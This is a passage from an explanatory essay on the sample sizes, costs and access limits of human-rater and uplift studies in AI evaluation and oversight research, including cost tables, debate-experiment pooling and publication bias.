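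Their rule of thumb for sample size has problems too. They suggest that if an attacker has a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, about 100 people should use the model, so that researchers can observe successes that occur about 1% of the time. But the chance of giving up is not the chance of succeeding. Even if the success rate were 1%, there would be a 37% chance that none of the 100 people succeeded. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 300 people, by the rule of three. Even then, one success would not show that the model had caused it.

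## What academic budgets can and cannot establish

A university team can afford enough judgments to detect a small difference between two chatbots if ordinary people can make each judgment in a couple of minutes. The same budget buys far fewer judgments when only experts can judge or when each judgment takes an hour. For some questions, more raters would hardly help because the team can't get access to the model it would need to study.

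### What a judgment costs

Many researchers recruit raters on Prolific, a website for paid research participants. According to Prolific's *What is your pricing?*, researchers should pay at least $12 an hour and may not pay less than $8. Prolific charges universities and nonprofits a fee of one third on top of that pay, and companies about 43%, so an hour at the recommended rate costs a university $16 and a company about $17.

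The cost of a judgment also depends on how fast raters work. Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026) assume 25 judgments an hour, which they call conservative, in *Qistas*, a plan for testing whether language models treat Iraq's communities evenly. At $16 an hour, each judgment would cost 64 cents, and their full plan of 14,400 judgments would take 576 hours and cost about $9,200. They set the budget for raters first and cut the study to fit. They could reduce the work to 360 hours by repeating some items less often, checking a smaller sample and testing ten models instead of twelve. Before collecting any data, they also calculate the smallest effect each main test could detect.

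Real studies have paid far less and far more. For *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), three undergraduates each spent about six hours marking model answers as right or wrong, producing 10,800 labels in total. Each received a $75 gift card, the most their department allowed, so a label cost about 2 cents. For *RAVEL* (2026), 36 people with training in writing or other fields scored texts for $10 per set of nine, or $1.11 per score.

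Specialists cost more. Prolific's *Domain Experts* recommends paying $30 to $100 an hour for people such as lawyers, programmers and health workers. Fortune (2026) reports that Mercor, which hires experts to grade AI systems, claims an average rate of $86.

### What three budgets can detect

The next table shows, for each budget, the smallest win rate above 50% that a study would detect with 80% power. As before, the clustering assumptions are that raters' personal win rates have a standard deviation of 5 points and that differences between prompts make up 30% of the variance of a single judgment. Crowd workers cost $16 an hour, and experts cost $100, which is $75 in pay plus the university fee. Each person works for one hour and makes 25 judgments, except in the last three rows, where a judgment takes an hour and each expert makes five.

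| Raters | Budget | Judgments | Detectable win rate, new prompt each time | Detectable win rate, 500 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | $1,000 | 1,550 | 54.0% | 54.9% |
| Crowd workers | $10,000 | 15,625 | 51.2% | 53.6% |
| Crowd workers | $100,000 | 156,250 | 50.4% | 53.4% |
| Experts, quick judgments | $1,000 | 250 | 59.9% | (too few judgments) |
| Experts, quick judgments | $10,000 | 2,500 | 53.1% | 54.4% |
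| Experts, quick judgments | $100,000 | 25,000 | 51.0% | 53.5% |
| Experts, one hour each | $1,000 | 10 | over 90% | (too few judgments) |
| Experts, one hour each | $10,000 | 100 | 64.3% | (too few judgments) |
| Experts, one hour each | $100,000 | 1,000 | 54.5% | 55.1% |

With 500 prompts, raising the crowd-worker budget from $1,000 to $100,000 lowers the smallest detectable win rate only from 54.9% to 53.4%. A team with that much money should therefore spend part of it on writing or collecting more prompts.

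The expert rows understate the smallest win rate a study could detect. With ten experts, a small-sample correction raises the figure from 59.9% to about 61%. A budget of $100,000 would pay for an hour's work from each of 1,000 experts, but few teams could find that many. If 30 experts did all the work, the smallest detectable win rate would be 52.7% instead of 51.0%. The table also leaves out ties, failed attention checks, software and the researchers' salaries.

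Even so, a shortage of money doesn't explain why so many published comparisons are small. The median paper that Mei and colleagues read had three raters and 170 items. If every rater judged every item, the 510 judgments would cost about $330 at crowd-worker rates. Under the table's assumptions, such a study could reliably detect only leads of at least 11 points, and a small-sample correction would raise that minimum. For the same $330, a study could split 510 different prompts among 20 people and detect a lead of about 7 points.

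Some of those papers needed raters that crowdsourcing sites can't easily supply. Of the papers that described their raters, half used domain experts, 31% used students and 13% used their own authors. Only 29% of all the papers gave any information about payment, so nobody can calculate what the field spends.

Oversight experiments cost more because judges have to read. If a crowd worker takes 15 minutes to read a debate and choose an answer, each judgment costs $4. At that rate, $10,000 buys 2,500 judgments, just enough to detect a rise in accuracy from 70% to 75% if all of them are independent. With $1,000, the smallest detectable gain is about 15 points, which is close to the largest gain reported in published debate experiments.

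### Sample sizes inside and outside companies

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is one of the largest recent evaluations with expert raters. It compared models' work with that of professionals on 220 tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a legal document or a spreadsheet. Each model produced three samples per task, and three experts graded each sample, which gives 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took over an hour on average, so at $86 an hour the grading would cost roughly $170,000 per model, or somewhat less if experts saved time by ranking several models' work together.

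Each task received nine comparisons, so the 1,980 comparisons give much less precision than the same number of independent ones would. If judgments on the same task have a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 3.4, and the study has the precision of about 580 independent comparisons, enough to detect a lead of about 6 points. An outside team could get similar precision from one comparison on each of 580 tasks, for about $50,000 in grading. But OpenAI released only 220 of the 1,320 tasks it wrote, and tasks are expensive too, because each took a professional seven hours to complete on average and several experts reviewed it.

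Other company studies have been small, and some of the largest experiments come from elsewhere.

| Who ran it | Study | Size |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Patwardhan and colleagues: professional tasks | 1,980 comparisons per model |
| OpenAI | Safety comparison of gpt-5-thinking and o3 | 25 raters |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 and biological threats, 2024 | 100 participants |
| Anthropic | Biology trial of Claude Mythos Preview | 33 participants |
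| Active Site, a nonprofit | Laboratory trial with novices | 153 participants |
| University political scientists | Stealth persuasion | 3,160 participants |
| Universities and Britain's AI Security Institute | Persuasion by chatbots, 2025 | 76,977 participants |

Volunteers can make a collection larger still. Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as a project at the University of California, Berkeley, and its users vote without pay in return for free access to the models. They choose their own prompts, so their votes measure which answers people like in ordinary use. Testing whether a judge with no access to the evidence finds the truth requires a controlled task with a known answer, so these votes can't establish that.

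At the small end, *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) used nine raters to compare twelve text generators and real text. Their 300 valid judgments covered all 78 possible pairs, an average of fewer than four per pair. Each source appeared in 41 to 49 comparisons, so the study could detect only overall win rates of about 70% or more. The paper therefore treats neighboring models in its ranking as statistically comparable. Keeping all 13 sources but naming one or two comparisons in advance would have given clearer answers about those pairs.

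### Access decides which questions teams ask

The gap between companies and universities is much wider in computing power than in raters. Allen and Taufer (2026) report in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* that companies produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, and that the research group Epoch AI identified none from academia. In a survey that year, a typical academic AI researcher could use about four graphics processors at a time, and 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing.

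These limits matter a great deal in oversight research, but little to a team that only compares two public chatbots, since it can buy their answers cheaply. Researchers have to train the debaters to test whether debate works better when models are trained for it, and they need access to an unreleased model to test how it changes what novices can do. If a university repeated OpenAI's 2024 biology study with ten times as many people, but without the unrestricted version of GPT-4, it would measure the combined effect of the model and its safeguards rather than the effect of the model alone.

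Developers offer academics free accounts and credits, but recipients may not be able to use them. Lavinda (2026), in *After the Award*, examined ten access programs and found that nine stated who could apply, while six did not state how long access lasted. In eight or nine, the public terms did not establish that recipients could use the award for the intended research without further action by the university. That figure is rough because language models did the coding, and two passes agreed poorly on this question. Lavinda also describes asking one American university for permission to use an awarded workspace with 25 seats. After 18 days, the only response was an automatic ticket. A single request can't show how common such delays are, but a wait of weeks is a problem when the model may change in the meantime.

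Shared public resources reach only some of the researchers who need them. Allen and Taufer report that the pilot of America's National AI Research Resource supported about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years. But between 2014 and 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive universities made up about 71% of the users of national computing resources and used about three-quarters of the computing time.

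Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, solve part of the problem because a team can keep an exact copy for years and modify it freely. But the largest need more than four processors, and results from open-weight models may not apply to a company's newest model.

### Trials that outlast their models

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies or were running them in mid-2025. Together they discussed 16 studies, with a median of 110 participants. The smallest had fewer than 20 and the largest nearly 5,000, but only three had more than 1,000. The interviewees came mostly from universities and independent institutes. Only one person from an AI company took part, despite repeated invitations.

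Several interviewees described compromises over recruitment. One wanted to study lawyers but used law students because lawyers' time was too expensive. With students, the same budget pays for more participants, but even a precise estimate for students may not answer the question about lawyers.

Another interviewee, working on a cybersecurity study, noticed that the same model had begun to refuse more requests, and the team could no longer get the earlier version. If an update reaches everyone in the group with model access at once, a trial still gives a fair comparison, but it measures the effect of a changing product. If participants start at different times, some receive a weaker treatment than others, and the average effect may not describe any one version.

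Righetti (2026), writing for METR, an organization that tests AI systems, drew lessons from helping to run the Active Site trial. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. Companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, so a trial of several months cannot guide the release decision. Righetti proposes running trials about twice a year to check whether the quick automatic tests used at each release still predict what people can do. This works only if a company can tighten a model's safeguards after release, which it cannot do for an open-weight model.

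The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Righetti argues that cost is less of a barrier than people assume, because large biology benchmarks have cost between about $0.4 million and $2.9 million. Finding staff was harder, especially people who could manage operations.

That judgment fits a company or a well-funded institute better than a university. Allen and Taufer calculate that the median research-intensive university spent $14.9 million on all its computing research in a year. In states covered by a federal program for places that have received less research money, the median was $6.1 million. The trial would have cost 13% of the first amount and 31% of the second. Staff and money are also hard to separate, since a team of four needs salaries for more than a year.

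Smaller effects are more expensive to detect because they require more participants. Detecting a doubling of the odds of success would have taken about 870 people instead of 153. At the trial's average of $12,400 per person, that comes to $10.8 million. Righetti says most of the costs were fixed, so the true figure would be lower. For example, if 60% of the trial's $1.9 million cost was fixed, the larger trial would cost about $5.5 million. Righetti also says that testing another model is straightforward once people have been recruited. However, adding a model reduces power, because dividing 153 people among three conditions leaves only 51 in each.

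### Conclusions that small studies can support

Large effects are cheap to detect. If 70% of people prefer one model, about 50 independent judgments give 80% power, which costs $32 with crowd workers and $5,000 with experts who need an hour per judgment. Zhang and colleagues' computer-based study, for example, found a large benefit, though it may not hold for people unlike the ten who did all the written and multiple-choice work.

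A small study can also prove that a failure is possible. One verified case is enough, although it doesn't show how common the failure is. If a model gives dangerous advice in 10% of sessions, 30 independent sessions have a 96% chance of including at least one case. Small studies can reveal specific failures too, such as the nonexistent red button in the ten-person pilot by Romero-Severson and colleagues.

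For short tasks, a university can get more from its budget by using a crossover design, which cut the number of judges needed from 252 to 63 in the earlier example.

Establishing small gains, equivalence or subgroup differences takes many more judgments, and whether a university can afford them depends on the price per judgment. Showing that two equally good models are within 3 points of each other takes about 2,400 independent judgments. After allowing for clustering, that costs about $1,900 with crowd workers and about $250,000 with hour-long expert judgments. In the earlier example of a protocol that helps novices 5 points more than experts, judgments at $4 each would cost about $2,000 to show the average benefit and about $33,000 to show the difference between the groups.

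### Does the gap bias the literature?

The gap could bias published research through sample size. If universities run small studies of oversight methods and companies run large ones, the companies' results will be more precise and may dominate. But nobody seems to have compared the two groups. Mei and colleagues did not separate papers by affiliation, and the examples above don't follow a simple pattern. For example, the 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues came largely from Anthropic but had five people per task.

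In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that computing power correlates with citations and national funding, but found no strong correlation with whether researchers work in universities or companies. This weakens the claim that published academic work is always short of resources. It provides little evidence about projects that never began because a team lacked computers or access, since those produce no papers.

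Selective publication can also distort the evidence. Three of the 16 uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed were not expected to be published, for proprietary or security reasons. The 16 came from referrals among colleagues, and even if they were a random sample, the 95% interval for the share of unpublished studies would run from 7% to 43%. The figure also doesn't show in which direction the missing results would shift the evidence. A company might withhold a finding that its model is dangerous, and a security institute might withhold the same finding to avoid helping an attacker.

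The evidence is stronger that access affects which questions researchers study. Outsiders can study public models in great depth, as the persuasion experiments show, but they depend on developers for unreleased models, versions without safeguards and fixed snapshots. The literature therefore probably contains too little independent work on those systems, regardless of study size. This doesn't make the existing results false, but readers often have to rely on the developer's claims alone about the systems that matter most for a release decision.

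Mei and colleagues released their coded data, so someone could test the claim about sample size fairly easily by adding each paper's affiliations and comparing the numbers of raters and items in company and university studies. The comparison would have to match studies by type, because a company that grades hour-long tasks and a university that rates summaries face different costs.

### How inconclusive studies can add up

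Teams that can't afford a large study can combine the results of several small ones in a meta-analysis, which gives more weight to the more precise estimates. The usual weight is 1 divided by the square of the estimate's standard error.

Suppose six university teams each test whether reviewers are more accurate with debates than with critiques. Accuracy is near 70%, all judgments are independent, and only a gain of 5 percentage points or more would matter.

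| Team | Judgments per protocol | Gain with debates | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | +5.0 points | −2.3 to +12.3 |
| B | 400 | −1.0 points | −7.4 to +5.4 |
| C | 400 | +4.0 points | −2.4 to +10.4 |
| D | 500 | −0.5 points | −6.2 to +5.2 |
| E | 600 | +0.5 points | −4.7 to +5.7 |
| F | 800 | +1.0 points | −3.5 to +5.5 |
| All six | 3,000 | +1.2 points | −1.1 to +3.5 |

Each of the six studies is an inconclusive null on its own, because its interval includes gains above 5 points. The combined interval excludes gains that large, so together the studies form an informative null. At $4 per judgment, each team would have spent between $2,400 and $6,400.

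Counting how many studies reached significance would have hidden this, because a reader could just as easily attribute six non-significant results to low power as to debates not helping. The pooled interval distinguishes between the two explanations.

The calculation assumes that debates have the same true effect for every team. If the effect varies between teams with a standard deviation of 3 points, perhaps because their questions differ, the pooled estimate becomes 1.3 points and its interval widens to −2.1 to +4.7. That still rules out an *average* gain of 5 points, but the gain at a seventh university could plausibly be as high as 8 points. Six studies are too few to measure this variation well, so a non-significant test for variation would be inconclusive.

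Selective publication would bias the pooled estimate. If only teams A and C published, because their results looked promising, the pooled gain would be 4.4 points with an interval from −0.4 to +9.2. Readers would think that debates are probably close to worthwhile. With selective publication, adding more studies makes the problem worse. Suppose debates have no effect, 24 teams each collect 500 judgments per protocol, and only the 12 or so with a positive estimate publish. Those 12 would report an average gain of about 2.3 points, with a pooled interval from about 0.7 to 4.0. The meta-analysis would show a statistically significant benefit that doesn't exist, and the narrow interval would make that benefit look well supported.

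Real oversight experiments can be pooled too. Michael, Khan, Rahman and their colleagues ran the four comparisons of debate with consultancy described earlier, one of which slightly favored consultancy. If their judgments are treated as independent, the pooled advantage of debate is about 9 points, with an interval from about 5 to 13. The null result with GPT-4 as debater barely changes the overall result. But the experiments used different debaters, judges and questions, and their average can't show that debate beats an adviser that chooses its own side.

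### Sharing data, sites and money

Pooling works best with raw judgments, because the analyst can then account for shared raters and items in the same way across studies. The analyst also needs to know what raters were told in order to judge whether two studies measured the same thing, but published papers often omit such basic details. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,667 tasks in which people labeled or judged text, from 1,603 papers on language processing. Papers usually gave the number of items (86%), but only 34% of tasks came with available instructions and 19% with information about rater training. Studies that evaluated models reported less than studies that built data sets.

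Language models have made it cheap to collect the details that papers report. Kunilovskaya and colleagues spent an estimated €6,300 of staff time coding 72 tasks by hand, or almost €90 each. They spent €8,300 to have a language model code the other 2,667, or about €3 each. The model matched the agreed human answers about 80% of the time, as often as two people matched each other. But no extraction method can recover judgments that a team never released.

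In a multi-site study, several teams agree on one protocol before anyone collects data and promise to publish all the results. This removes the selective reporting that biases a meta-analysis. It also brings in more raters and prompts. A $10,000 crowd study can detect a win rate of 51.8% if six teams each contribute 500 prompts, compared with 53.6% if one team uses only its own 500. However, the teams have to coordinate, and a badly designed protocol affects every site.

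Several sites could also share a laboratory trial. Six trials the size of Active Site's would include 918 people, slightly more than the 870 needed to detect doubled odds. All six would have to use the same version of the model, or the pooled result would average over different models. Interviewees told Paskov and colleagues that developers could help by guaranteeing fixed versions for the length of a study, through secure access where necessary. They also suggested shared libraries of tasks, so that each team doesn't have to invent and test its own. One interviewee proposed using the gradual release of new products as a natural experiment. If a company gives a tool to some users earlier than others for technical reasons, researchers can compare the groups without paying to recruit anyone. This approach suits research on productivity better than research on weapons, because few ordinary users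 would attempt weapons-related tasks.

For the largest trials, Righetti suggests that AI companies pool their contributions or that government AI safety institutes run the studies. Paskov and colleagues also see a role for public and philanthropic funders where no single organization has a reason to pay for the work. Pooling would spread the cost and let one trial compare several companies' models, but it would also make researchers depend on the companies whose products they test. One interviewee noted that a contract can protect the right to publish, though a small team may have little power to negotiate one. The agreement should set the main outcome and the smallest effect of interest, and guarantee the right to publish, before the first payment, while the funders don't yet know which result they would prefer to keep private.
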